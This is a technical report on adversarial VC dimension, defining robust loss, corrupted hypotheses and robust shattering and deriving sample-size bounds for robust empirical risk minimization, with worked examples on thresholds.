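# Adversarial VC dimension and robust shattering

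## Shattering, VC dimension and learning from perturbed inputs

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how richly a class of classifiers can label points. In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learning algorithm needs, a class with a larger VC dimension generally takes more examples to learn. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal introduced the adversarial VC dimension in 2018 for the harder problem of learning when an adversary may alter each input before the classifier labels it. They were motivated by adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier err. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) reproduces a well-known example from 2013, in which Szegedy and colleagues slightly perturbed a photograph of a school bus and an image classifier labelled it an ostrich.

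### Learning from labelled examples

Binary classification assigns one of two labels, here -1 and +1, to each input x. For example, the input may be a photograph, written as a list of p numbers, and the label may record whether it shows a bus. An unknown probability distribution D produces pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The learner gets a sample of m independent pairs from D and must output a predictor, a function from inputs to labels. The risk of a predictor is the probability that it mislabels the input in a new pair from D. Its empirical risk is the fraction of the sample that it mislabels.

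The learner usually starts from a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate predictors fixed in advance. Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning defines what it means to learn such a class. H is PAC learnable if, for every error tolerance ε and failure probability δ between 0 and 1, there are a learning rule and a sample size m such that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the rule outputs a predictor with risk at most ε. The same m must work for every distribution D. The definition says "probably" because an unlucky sample can misrepresent D, and "approximately" because the learner does not have to find the right function exactly.

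That definition assumes that some hypothesis in H has zero risk, which is the realizable setting. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. Labels may be noisy or the true rule may lie outside H, so the learner only has to come within ε of the lowest risk achievable in H.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

For a finite class H in the realizable setting, a sample of size m = (1/ε)(log |H| + log(1/δ)) suffices for any learner that picks a hypothesis in H with no errors on the sample. Most classes of interest are infinite, which makes this bound infinite too. But m points have only 2^m possible patterns of labels, so even an infinite class behaves like a finite one on a given list of points. The VC dimension comes from counting the patterns that the class can produce.

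H *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of assigning -1 and +1 to them, some hypothesis in H produces that assignment. The VC dimension of H, written VC(H) or d, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. If H shatters sets of every size, d is infinite.

Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. The threshold at t labels x with +1 if x ≥ t and with -1 otherwise. A single point can get either label, depending on whether t is above it. But for two points a < b, no threshold labels a with +1 and b with -1, because if a ≥ t then b ≥ t too.

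A halfspace in the plane labels everything on one side of a straight line +1 and everything on the other side -1. Three points that form a triangle can get all eight patterns of labels, because a line can separate any one corner from the other two or miss the triangle altogether. No set of four points can get all sixteen patterns. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If all four lie on a line, no halfspace can give them alternating labels. Halfspaces therefore have VC dimension 3 in the plane, and p + 1 in p dimensions.

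A class has VC dimension at least d if it shatters some set of d points, even if it fails to shatter others of the same size. Halfspaces in the plane have d = 3, although they cannot shatter three collinear points because no line separates the middle point from both its neighbours. Proving an upper bound of d is more demanding, since it requires showing that no set of d + 1 points can be shattered.

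Once m exceeds d, then, every set of m points lacks at least one of its 2^m patterns. One might guess that it could lack only a few. In fact nearly all of them go missing, and this is the content of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. If H has VC dimension d, then on any m points, with m ≥ d ≥ 1, the number of patterns H produces is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where C(m, i) counts the ways to choose i points out of m, and e is about 2.718. For fixed d the right-hand side grows like a power of m, while 2^m grows exponentially. With d = 3 and m = 100 the sum is 166,751 and the simpler form (em/d)^d is about 744,000. The number of conceivable patterns is about 10^30. Thresholds meet the sum exactly: m distinct points on a line leave m + 1 places to put t, as far as the labels are concerned, and for d = 1 the sum is m + 1.

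### Why a finite dimension makes learning work

The natural way to learn is empirical risk minimization (ERM), choosing a hypothesis in H with the least empirical risk, but it can fail badly. Suppose H contains every function from the real line to the two labels, and the learner picks the one that repeats the observed labels on the sample points and gives -1 everywhere else. This function has zero empirical risk, but its true risk is 1 if D spreads smoothly over the line and every true label is +1.

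The law of large numbers does not guarantee that ERM succeeds, because it applies only to a hypothesis fixed before the sample is drawn. The empirical risk of such a hypothesis approaches its true risk as m grows. ERM chooses its hypothesis after seeing the sample, and it favours hypotheses whose empirical risk happens to fall below their true risk. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the main insight of VC theory is that ERM's success depends on the worst case over all the functions the learner could have chosen.

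Hence the notion of uniform convergence. A class has this property if, with enough data, every hypothesis in it has an empirical risk close to its true risk at the same time, and the amount of data does not depend on D. Given that, the case for ERM takes three steps, which *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) sets out with a tolerance of ε/2. Suppose every empirical risk lies within ε/2 of the corresponding true risk. The true risk of the ERM choice is then at most its empirical risk plus ε/2. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of any other hypothesis in H, including the truly best one. And the empirical risk of the best hypothesis exceeds its true risk by at most ε/2. Adding up, the ERM choice comes within ε of the best that H can do, which is what the agnostic setting demands. (If no hypothesis attains the lowest risk, one can run the same argument with hypotheses that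 come as close to it as one likes.)

The proof that a finite d gives uniform convergence starts with one fixed hypothesis. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its empirical and true risk differ by more than ε is at most 2 exp(-2mε²). For N hypotheses, the probability that any of them deviates this much is at most N times this bound. This is useless for infinitely many hypotheses, so the classical proof introduces a second, imaginary sample of m points and compares the error rates on the two samples instead of comparing one of them with the true risk. Then only the 2m sample points matter, and hypotheses that give them the same labels count as one. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, there are at most (2em/d)^d distinct labelings. This number grows polynomially in m, while the probability of a large deviation for each labeling shrinks exponentially, so their product goes to zero. If d is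 infinite, H produces all 2^m patterns on some set of every size m, and the argument no longer gives a useful bound.

The converse holds too. *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) lists four equivalent conditions: H has finite VC dimension, H is PAC learnable in the realizable setting, H is PAC learnable in the agnostic setting, and every ERM rule learns H. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) gives the equivalence between finite VC dimension and uniform convergence under the same name, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the uniform convergence part in 1971. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth adapted it to Valiant's model in 1989, according to the history in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025). The theorem needs a mild measurability assumption, which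 ensures that the relevant events have well-defined probabilities. *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) shows that ERM can fail without it even at d = 1. The rest of this report makes the assumption without restating it.

The VC dimension d also determines how much data is needed. In the realizable setting, as Gourdeau records, any learner that picks a hypothesis in H with no errors on its sample succeeds with a constant times (1/ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) examples, and no learner can succeed with fewer than a constant times (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)). These bounds differ by a factor of log(1/ε), which Hanneke removed in 2016 with a better learning algorithm. Agnostic learning requires more examples by roughly a factor of 1/ε. The theory of ordinary learning is therefore close to complete, since the VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable and approximately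 how many examples are needed.

### An adversary at test time

All of this assumes that test inputs reach the classifier exactly as drawn from D. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) models interference with a map U that assigns each input x a perturbation set U(x). At test time, the adversary may replace x with any member of U(x). The learner knows U, and the only restriction on U is that every U(x) is nonempty.

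The standard example is a small ball around an image x. For a radius r, U(x) contains every image that differs from x by at most r in each pixel. When r is small, a person would hardly notice the change, but U(x) is still very large. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and r is 8, each pixel can take up to 17 values, so an image with p pixels can have up to 17^p perturbations. With real-valued pixels, there are infinitely many.

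The *robust loss* of a predictor h on a pair (x, y) is 1 if h mislabels at least one point of U(x), and 0 otherwise:

robust loss of h at (x, y) = max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y],

where 1[...] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The *robust risk* of h is its expected robust loss on a fresh pair from D. In other words, it is the probability that the adversary finds a perturbation that works. Setting U(x) = {x} brings back the ordinary loss and the ordinary risk.

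Thresholds on a line show the effect. Let U(x) be the interval from x - r to x + r. The threshold at t has robust loss 0 on a positive example only if x - r ≥ t, and on a negative example only if x + r < t. Any x from t - r up to, but not including, t + r has robust loss 1 whichever label it carries, because the threshold labels some points in its interval positive and others negative. A threshold with zero ordinary risk can therefore have a large robust risk if D puts much of its weight close to t. The realizable setting is also more demanding in robust learning, because it requires some hypothesis in H to have zero *robust* risk. In the agnostic setting, the learner is compared with the lowest robust risk in H.

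In these definitions, y is the label of the original x and has to hold on the whole of U(x). That suits a photograph of a bus under faint noise better than a handwritten 3 when r is large enough to turn it into an 8. Gourdeau instead counts a perturbed input as an error only when the predictor disagrees with the true labelling function at the perturbed point. She proves that, under this definition, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for all distributions once the adversary can flip a single input bit. Her impossibility result does not carry over to the literature on the adversarial VC dimension, because that literature uses the definition with the fixed label y.

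The m training examples are clean, independent draws from D. The adversary acts only after training, in an evasion attack that alters inputs at test time. Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data to spoil the resulting classifier, require different mathematics and are not considered here.

The obvious way to learn against such an adversary is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses a hypothesis in H with the least average robust loss on the sample. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, identifies RERM with adversarial training, in which practitioners fit a model to the training data together with adversarial perturbations of it. Finding the minimizer can be computationally hard, and most early work addressed that problem. The statistical question is whether a hypothesis with low robust loss on the sample also has low robust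 loss on new data. Montasser and colleagues cite an empirical reason for doubt, a 2018 observation by Schmidt and others that the gap between robust risk on the sample and on new data can be large even when the gap in ordinary risk is not.

RERM is a *proper* learner, which means it must output a member of H. An *improper* learner may output any predictor, such as the majority vote of three halfspaces, which in general is not a halfspace. In ordinary learning, requiring a proper learner adds little to the amount of data needed, since ERM is proper and works for every class of finite VC dimension. The requirement matters much more under an adversary, and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) both use improper learning to reach their guarantees.

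Some bounds for improper learners also involve the *dual VC dimension* d*, the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. It is always below 2^(d+1), and for halfspaces it is of the same order as d.

Justifying RERM in the same way as ERM requires uniform convergence of the robust loss. This requires the *robust loss class*, rather than H itself, to be simple enough. The robust loss class contains one function for each hypothesis in H, which maps (x, y) to the hypothesis's robust loss at that point. Its VC dimension is called the adversarial VC dimension. Without an adversary, the loss class has the same VC dimension as H. The ordinary loss at (x, y) is 1 exactly when h(x) differs from y, so the losses on a set of labelled points determine the labels h predicts, and vice versa. With an adversary, this correspondence fails because the loss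 at (x, y) depends on how h behaves on all of U(x), which may be infinite. The VC dimension d of H only limits the patterns H can produce on finite sets of points, so it is not obvious how large the adversarial VC dimension can be for a given d.

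## How the adversarial VC dimension is defined

*PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defines the adversarial VC dimension by moving the adversary from the loss into the hypotheses. Each h in H is replaced by a new function that accounts for what the adversary can do at every input. The dimension then comes from counting the error patterns these functions produce on labelled points.

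The set U(x) contains the inputs that count as near x, typically those at most r away. Raising r adds points to each U(x), so it never lowers the robust risk of any hypothesis, but it can raise or lower the dimension.

### Corrupted hypotheses

Given a hypothesis h and a perturbation map U, the *corrupted hypothesis* h_U has three possible outputs:

- h_U(x) = -1 if h(z) = -1 for every z in U(x);
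- h_U(x) = +1 if h(z) = +1 for every z in U(x);
- h_U(x) = ⊥ if h takes both values on U(x).

The symbol ⊥ means "always wrong". If h takes both values on U(x), the adversary can cause an error whatever the true label is, by choosing a point of U(x) where h gives the other one. Exactly one of the three cases applies to each x, because U(x) is nonempty. (On an empty set, the conditions for -1 and +1 would both hold trivially.)

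If h is a halfspace in the plane and U(x) is the disc of radius r around x, the corrupted version of h outputs ⊥ inside a strip of width 2r centred on the boundary line and agrees with h elsewhere.

The output ⊥ incurs the same loss as a wrong label, whereas an abstention usually incurs less. The classifier used at test time is still h, which returns -1 or +1 on whatever input the adversary supplies. The corrupted hypothesis h_U is not deployed, and it is a function of the clean input x, which the classifier may never receive.

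The construction is useful because the robust risk of h equals the ordinary risk of h_U. To prove this, it is enough to compare the losses on a single pair (x, y). Suppose first that h has the same value c everywhere on U(x). Then h has robust loss 1 exactly when c differs from y, and since h_U(x) = c, the ordinary loss of h_U is also 1 exactly when c differs from y. Now suppose that h takes both values on U(x). One of those values differs from y, so the robust loss of h is 1. The output of h_U is ⊥, which is neither -1 nor +1, so the ordinary loss of h_U is 1 too. In every case,

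robust loss of h at (x, y) = 1[h_U(x) ≠ y],

and averaging both sides over the distribution D gives the result.

This argument does not depend on D, so it also holds for the average over a training sample. RERM on H therefore amounts to ordinary ERM on the class of corrupted hypotheses, and Cullina and colleagues can apply the standard ERM proof techniques to that class.

Despite this equivalence, Montasser and colleagues note that robust learning cannot, in general, be phrased as ordinary supervised learning with a modified class or loss. The equality of risks applies to one predictor at a time, and it only covers functions that are the corrupted version of some predictor. An improper learner for the corrupted problem could output a function g with g(x) = +1 and g(x') = -1, even when U(x) and U(x') share a point. No predictor has g as its corrupted version, since it would have to give the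 shared point both labels. A proper learner avoids this problem because it always outputs some h in H, and hence some h_U.

The proof does not require binary labels. Qi and Wilder (2019), in *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, extend the corrupted hypothesis to several classes by keeping the label of x when h gives that label throughout U(x), and using ⊥ otherwise. They also propose a version for continuous outputs, which keeps h(x) if every output on U(x) is within a tolerance of h(x), and uses ⊥ if two outputs on U(x) differ by more than the tolerance. Both conditions can hold at once. For instance, if the tolerance is 1 and h(x) = 0, U(x) may contain points with outputs -1 and +1, which are each within 1 of h(x) but differ by 2. The continuous version therefore needs another rule to define a function.

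### Counting error patterns

Cullina and colleagues define the adversarial VC dimension by counting patterns of losses on labelled points, rather than the patterns of labels on unlabelled points that ordinary shattering counts. Given m pairs (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_m, y_m), where each y_i is -1 or +1, each h in H produces a string of m bits. The i-th bit is the robust loss of h at (x_i, y_i), or equivalently 1[h_U(x_i) ≠ y_i]. The robust loss class shatters the m pairs if all 2^m strings occur as h ranges over H. The *adversarial VC dimension* AVC(H, U) is the largest m for which the robust loss class shatters some set of m pairs, or infinite if there is no largest m.

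Written out in terms of h, shattering means that for every way of splitting the pairs into a group to get right and a group to get wrong, H contains a hypothesis with two properties:

- for each pair in the group to get right, it gives label y_i at every point of U(x_i);
- for each pair in the group to get wrong, it gives the other label at one or more points of U(x_i).

To get a pair right, h must predict the correct label on the whole perturbation set, which may be infinite, but a single misclassified point is enough to get it wrong. In ordinary shattering, both outcomes depend only on the value of h at x_i. The dimension VC_U(H), by contrast, counts only patterns in which h is constant on every perturbation set, so ⊥ never appears.

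Montasser and colleagues define the same quantity without corrupted hypotheses, as the VC dimension of the robust loss class. The two definitions agree because, by the equality just proved, the functions in that class are the losses of the corrupted hypotheses. The direct definition is shorter, but the corrupted hypotheses make it easier to see which patterns are possible.

AVC depends on U as well as on H. One NIPS 2018 reviewer of *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* thought "dimension" was too strong a name for a quantity that also varies with the nearness relation. AVC can be smaller than VC(H), which at first confused the same reviewer because VC(H) already governs learning without an adversary. The two facts are consistent because ordinary learning is the case U(x) = {x}, where AVC equals VC(H), and a different U defines a different learning problem.

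Another NIPS reviewer objected that the paper called learning possible whenever the learner's risk approaches the best risk in H, even if that best risk is close to 1. In an extreme case, every U(x) is so large that every h in H takes both values on it. Then every corrupted hypothesis outputs ⊥ everywhere, and every robust loss is 1. Only one error pattern occurs, so AVC is 0, and any h in H achieves the best robust risk, which is 1. A low AVC means that a learner needs few examples to get close to the best robust risk in H, however high that risk is.

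### Why the labels now matter

In ordinary learning the choice of labels makes no difference to shattering, because changing y_i only flips the i-th bit of every string and leaves the number of strings the same. With an adversary, this symmetry breaks down because of the third output:

| Output of h_U at x | Loss if the label is -1 | Loss if the label is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 1 | 0 |
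| ⊥ | 1 | 1 |

Changing the label flips the bit in the rows for -1 and +1 but leaves it at 1 in the row for ⊥, so the number of patterns can depend on the labels. Let H contain two hypotheses, f and g, and take a single input x. Suppose f gives +1 on all of U(x), while g takes both values there. With label +1, f has loss 0 and g has loss 1, so the robust loss class shatters the pair (x, +1). With label -1, both have loss 1, so it does not shatter (x, -1). Both f and g may label x itself +1, so their labels on x alone do not determine whether the robust loss class shatters (x, +1) or (x, -1).

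On m inputs, corrupted hypotheses can produce up to 3^m output patterns. Fixing the labels merges ⊥ with the wrong label at each input, which leaves at most 2^m loss patterns, and which patterns merge depends on the labels. For this reason, the definition of AVC maximizes over labels as well as inputs, and Cullina and colleagues work with the loss class rather than the hypotheses.

A shattered set can still contain each input only once. It cannot contain two copies of the same pair, because the copies always have the same loss. It also cannot contain both (x, -1) and (x, +1), because shattering requires a pattern with loss 0 on both pairs, and no row of the table has two zeros.

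The same reasoning applies to different inputs with overlapping perturbation sets. If (x, -1) and (x', +1) belong to a shattered set and some z lies in both U(x) and U(x'), then the hypothesis with loss 0 on both pairs would have to label z both -1 and +1. Members of a shattered set with opposite labels must therefore have disjoint perturbation sets. When each U(x) is a closed ball of radius r around x in p-dimensional space, inputs with opposite labels must be more than 2r apart. The perturbation sets of members with the same label may overlap.

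Labels do not increase the VC dimension if one fixes the perturbations in advance. Hanneke and Shaeiri use this fact in a 2026 proof. They choose one perturbation z_i for each example that their learner gets wrong, then keep the z_i fixed while h varies over H. The errors at these points are the labels that h gives them with some bits flipped, so the error patterns have VC dimension at most d.

Under the robust loss, the adversary may choose a different z in U(x_i) for each h. If each labelled point had a single perturbation that was worst for all hypotheses, the argument with fixed points would give AVC ≤ d. AVC can therefore exceed d only because the adversary can adapt the perturbation to the hypothesis.

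### Enlarged regions

The errors also have a geometric description. Let P be the positive region of h, where h outputs +1, and let N be its negative region, where h outputs -1. For any set A of inputs, define the enlargement of A by U as

A^U = {x : U(x) contains at least one point of A}.

An input x with label -1 has robust loss 1 exactly when the adversary can move it into P, which means that x lies in P^U. An input with label +1 has robust loss 1 exactly when it lies in N^U. The robust risk is therefore the sum of two probabilities:

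robust risk of h = Pr(y = -1 and x in P^U) + Pr(y = +1 and x in N^U).

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) derives this pair of error sets from a region and its complement. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) does the same for any number of classes, by enlarging the set on which the classifier gets each class wrong. When U(x) is the closed ball of radius r around x, A^U is the union of these balls over all points x in A. This union is the Minkowski sum of A and the closed ball of radius r centred at the origin. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) describes the operation as thickening the set's boundary by r.

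Without an adversary, P^U = P and N^U = N. These sets are complements, so either one determines the other. With an adversary, both regions grow. Together they still cover the whole space, but they may overlap, and h_U outputs ⊥ exactly on the overlap.

This picture leads to simple bounds on AVC. As h ranges over H, its enlarged positive regions form a family of sets. Let V₋ be the VC dimension of that family, with membership of a set playing the part of a label. Let V₊ be the VC dimension of the family of enlarged negative regions. Then

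max(V₋, V₊) ≤ AVC(H, U) ≤ V₋ + V₊.

The lower bound comes from giving every point the same label. If all the labels are -1, the loss patterns show only which points lie in P^U, so the robust loss class can shatter V₋ such pairs. Labels of +1 give V₊ in the same way. For the upper bound, any set of pairs that the robust loss class shatters can be split by label. Every subset of a shattered set is also shattered, so at most V₋ of the pairs have label -1 and at most V₊ have label +1.

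The formula for the robust risk is valid only if the enlarged regions have well-defined probabilities. They may not, because the Minkowski sum of two measurable sets need not be measurable, as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out. Cullina and colleagues require only that, for each point z, the set of inputs that the adversary can move to z be measurable. This condition is too weak for the formula, because an enlarged region can be a union of uncountably many such sets, and such a union need not be measurable. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead assume that A^U is measurable whenever A is.

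*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* proves that the enlarged regions are measurable for balls. One can also replace A^U with the set of points at distance at most r from A, which is always closed. The two sets may differ at the edges. If A is the open interval from 0 to 1, A^U leaves out the endpoints -r and 1 + r, whereas the distance-based set includes them. This difference does not affect the robust risk when the data have a density.

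### Thresholds on a line

Thresholds are simple enough to work out by hand, again with U(x) the interval from x - r to x + r. The corrupted version of the threshold at t outputs -1 for x < t - r, ⊥ for t - r ≤ x < t + r, and +1 for x ≥ t + r. Solving for t gives the conditions for an error:

- (a, -1) has robust loss 1 exactly when t ≤ a + r;
- (b, +1) has robust loss 1 exactly when t > b - r.

Thresholds can shatter the single pair (a, -1), because a threshold above a + r gets it right and one at or below a + r gets it wrong. The AVC is therefore at least 1.

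The enlarged positive region of the threshold at t is the half-line x ≥ t - r, and its enlarged negative region is the half-line x < t + r. Each family of regions consists of half-lines pointing in one direction, so V₋ = V₊ = 1. By the bounds above, AVC is therefore 1 or 2. Two pairs with the same label cannot form a shattered set, since that would make V₋ or V₊ at least 2. A shattered set of size two would therefore have to consist of two points with opposite labels, (a, -1) and (b, +1).

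To get both wrong, a threshold must satisfy t ≤ a + r and t > b - r. Such a t exists exactly when b - r < a + r, or

b - a < 2r.

To get both right, it must satisfy t > a + r and t ≤ b - r. Such a t exists exactly when a + r < b - r, or

b - a > 2r.

The gap b - a cannot be both below and above 2r. If b lies to the left of a, the gap is negative, and no threshold classifies both correctly. The robust loss class therefore cannot shatter any two pairs, so AVC = 1 for every radius r, the same as the ordinary VC dimension of thresholds.

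Which pattern is missing depends on the distance between the points. Let r = 1, with the negative point at a = 0. If the positive point is at b = 3, thresholds with t ≤ 1 get only the negative point wrong, those with 1 < t ≤ 2 get both right, and those with t > 2 get only the positive point wrong. No threshold gets both wrong. If the positive point is instead at b = 1, thresholds with t ≤ 0 get only the negative point wrong, those with 0 < t ≤ 1 get both wrong, and those with t > 1 get only the positive point wrong. No threshold gets both right. Each case produces only three of the four patterns needed for shattering.

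The error conditions also explain why the adversary does not change the dimension here. The pair (a, -1) has robust loss 1 exactly when the threshold mislabels a + r, and (b, +1) has robust loss 1 exactly when it mislabels b - r. The adversary's best move is therefore to push negative points right by r and positive points left by r, whatever t is. Because this perturbation is worst for every hypothesis, the argument with fixed points applies and gives AVC ≤ d = 1. For halfspaces in two or more dimensions, the worst direction to push a point depends on the boundary's orientation, so proving AVC = d requires a different argument.

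## Sample-size bounds from the adversarial VC dimension

If the adversarial VC dimension is finite, RERM works. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, another version of the paper that introduced the dimension, prove this as their Theorem 1. They show that there is a universal constant C such that a sample of size

m = C (AVC log(AVC/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

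is enough for RERM. With probability at least 1 - δ, it then outputs a hypothesis whose robust risk is within ε of the lowest robust risk in H. Here AVC is short for AVC(H, U), and all logarithms are natural. The setting is agnostic, and the same m works for every distribution D.

This is the ordinary agnostic bound with AVC in place of d. The perturbation map U affects the bound only through AVC, so for a fixed AVC the bound is the same whether each U(x) has two members or infinitely many.

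### Deriving the bound

Cullina and colleagues prove the theorem in one sentence that cites four results. The argument below fills in the steps, with slightly different constants.

RERM on H is ERM on the corrupted hypotheses, so the problem can be analysed without further reference to the adversary. Each h in H defines a 0-1 function on labelled pairs, and the learner picks a function with the smallest sample average.

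The next step measures how flexible this family is on the sample. Each h produces a string v of m bits, its robust losses on the m training pairs. Let T be the set of all these strings, and let s_1, ..., s_m be random signs, each +1 or -1 with probability 1/2. The *Rademacher complexity* of T is

Rad(T) = (1/m) E[ max over v in T of (s_1 v_1 + ... + s_m v_m) ].

Rad(T) measures how closely some string in T can match random signs. If T contains a single string, Rad(T) is 0, because the signs average out. If T contains all 2^m strings, one of them always has a 1 exactly where the sign is +1, so Rad(T) is 1/2. For thresholds with r = 1 and the pairs (0, -1) and (1, +1), T contains 10, 11 and 01. The maximum signed sum over T is 2 for the signs (+, +), 1 for each mixed pair and -1 for (-, -). These average 3/4, and dividing by m = 2 gives Rad(T) = 3/8.

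To connect this with risk, let G be the largest amount by which the robust risk of any hypothesis in H exceeds its empirical robust risk. As in the classical proof, introduce a second sample of m pairs and compare the two sample averages. Swapping the i-th pair of one sample with the i-th pair of the other does not change their joint distribution, so one can attach a random sign to each difference. Splitting the differences into two sums then gives

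E[G] ≤ 2 E[Rad(T)].

Replacing one training pair changes G by at most 1/m, so McDiarmid's inequality implies that G exceeds its mean by more than √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ/2.

Now let h* be the best hypothesis in H. Because h* does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, and its empirical robust risk exceeds its robust risk by more than √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ/2. The RERM output has an empirical robust risk no higher than that of h*. Adding up, with probability at least 1 - δ,

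excess robust risk ≤ 2 E[Rad(T)] + √(2 log(2/δ)/m).

Cullina and colleagues use a version of this inequality with the complexity of the actual sample and a larger second term, which affects only C.

Massart's lemma bounds Rad(T) by the number of strings in T, which we call N. Subtracting 1/2 from every bit leaves Rad(T) unchanged and turns each string into a list of m numbers equal to ±1/2. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality bounds exp(λ E[max]) by the expected maximum of exp(λ(s_1 v_1 + ... + s_m v_m)). A maximum of positive numbers is at most their sum, and each of the N terms has expectation at most exp(λ²m/8). Taking logarithms and choosing the best λ gives

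Rad(T) ≤ √(log N / (2m)).

The last step counts the strings. The Sauer–Shelah lemma holds for any family of 0-1 functions, whatever they are functions of, so it applies to the robust loss class on labelled pairs. The VC dimension of that class is AVC by definition. Hence N ≤ (em/AVC)^AVC when m ≥ AVC ≥ 1, and

excess robust risk ≤ √(2 AVC log(em/AVC)/m) + √(2 log(2/δ)/m).

Both terms are at most ε/2 if m ≥ 8 AVC log(em/AVC)/ε² and m ≥ 8 log(2/δ)/ε². The first condition has m on both sides, but the logarithm grows so slowly that a constant times (AVC/ε²) log(AVC/ε) suffices when AVC/ε is at least 2. Solving for m/AVC instead removes AVC from the logarithm, replacing log(AVC/ε) with log(2/ε).

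### Removing the logarithm

The remaining logarithm comes from Massart's lemma, which treats the N strings as if they were all far apart, even though many of them differ in only a few positions and so match a given set of random signs about equally well.

A technique called chaining takes this into account. It approximates each string by a member of a coarse list, then corrects the approximation with finer and finer lists. At step k, the approximation may differ from the string in a fraction of about 4^(-k) of the positions. Haussler proved in 1995 that a list of about (c · 4^k)^AVC strings is enough for this, where c is a constant. The size of the list does not depend on m. Applying Massart's lemma to each correction gives a term of order 2^(-k) √(AVC (k+1)/m), because the corrections shrink while the lists grow. The sum of 2^(-k) √(k+1) over all k is below 3, so Rad(T) is at most a constant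 times √(AVC/m). The sample size falls to

m = C' (AVC + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

for another constant C'.

Cullina and colleagues mention the improvement only in a footnote, without stating the result. One NIPS reviewer asked them what chaining would give, and another told them to prove the claim or remove it. Montasser and colleagues describe the sample complexity of RERM as linear in the VC dimension of the robust loss class.

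*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states an upper bound of the same order, for any 0-1 loss on labelled pairs, on the sample size needed to bring the lowest empirical risk within ε of the lowest true risk. It also states a lower bound of the same order, which cannot hold in general. If some hypothesis has loss 0 on every pair, the lowest empirical risk and the lowest true risk are both 0 for any sample, however large the VC dimension is.

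### When some hypothesis has zero robust risk

In the realizable setting, RERM returns a hypothesis with no robust errors on the sample, and a sample of order

(AVC log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

is enough. RERM can fail only if some hypothesis with robust risk above ε makes no robust error on the sample. A fixed hypothesis of this kind escapes detection with probability at most (1 - ε)^m ≤ exp(-εm). To cover all of H, imagine a second sample again. If m is at least 8/ε, a hypothesis with robust risk above ε makes at least εm/2 errors on the second sample with probability at least 1/2.

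Now pool the 2m pairs and split them at random into two samples of m. If a string has j errors among the 2m pairs, the chance that they all land in the second sample is at most 2^(-j). There are at most (2em/AVC)^AVC strings, so the probability that RERM fails is at most

2 (2em/AVC)^AVC · 2^(-εm/2).

Making this smaller than δ gives the stated rate. The rate has ε rather than ε² in the denominator because a single observed error rules out a hypothesis. In the agnostic setting, the learner has to distinguish hypotheses whose error rates differ by ε, and the average of m losses varies by chance by roughly 1/√m, so the denominator has ε².

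To get a sense of scale, take AVC = 785. This is the ordinary VC dimension of halfspaces on images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the next section proves that norm-bounded perturbations leave it unchanged. Without constants and without the log(1/δ) term, the bounds come to:

| Bound | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| AVC log(AVC/ε)/ε² (Theorem 1) | 3,030,000 | 13,000,000 |
| AVC/ε² (with chaining) | 314,000 | 1,256,000 |
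| AVC log(1/ε)/ε (realizable) | 47,000 | 116,000 |

Greater confidence requires few additional examples. For δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) is about 4.6, which adds fewer than 2,000 examples to the agnostic bounds at ε = 0.05. The constants matter more, and solving the explicit inequality derived above for the same ε and δ gives about 6.6 million examples. These figures are sufficient for the worst possible distribution, but far fewer examples may be enough for a particular one.

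### How good the learned hypothesis is

Theorem 1 compares the output of RERM with the best hypothesis in H, whose own robust risk may be high. That risk cannot fall as the adversary gets stronger. If U_1(x) is contained in U_2(x) for every x, then any perturbation in U_1(x) that makes h err is also in U_2(x), so the robust risk of h is at least as high under U_2. Since this holds for every h, the lowest robust risk in H is at least as high under U_2. This is Lemma 1 of Cullina and colleagues.

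The sample bound gives little information about the lowest robust risk a class can achieve, as thresholds show. Let x be uniform between -1 and 1, with label +1 if x ≥ 0 and -1 otherwise. For a radius r up to 1/2, the threshold at 0 errs on every x from -r up to r, which has probability r, and no other threshold does better. For larger r, giving every input the same label is best and has robust risk 1/2. The AVC of thresholds is 1 for every r, so the sample bound does not change with r. With r = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that RERM's robust risk is at most 0.35.

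By the same monotonicity, a hypothesis trained against a strong adversary does at least as well against a weaker one, but it may not be close to the best hypothesis for the weaker one. In this example, every threshold from -0.3 to 0.3 has robust risk 0.3 when r = 0.3, so RERM might return the threshold at 0.3. At r = 0.1, that threshold has robust risk 0.2, while the threshold at 0 has robust risk 0.1.

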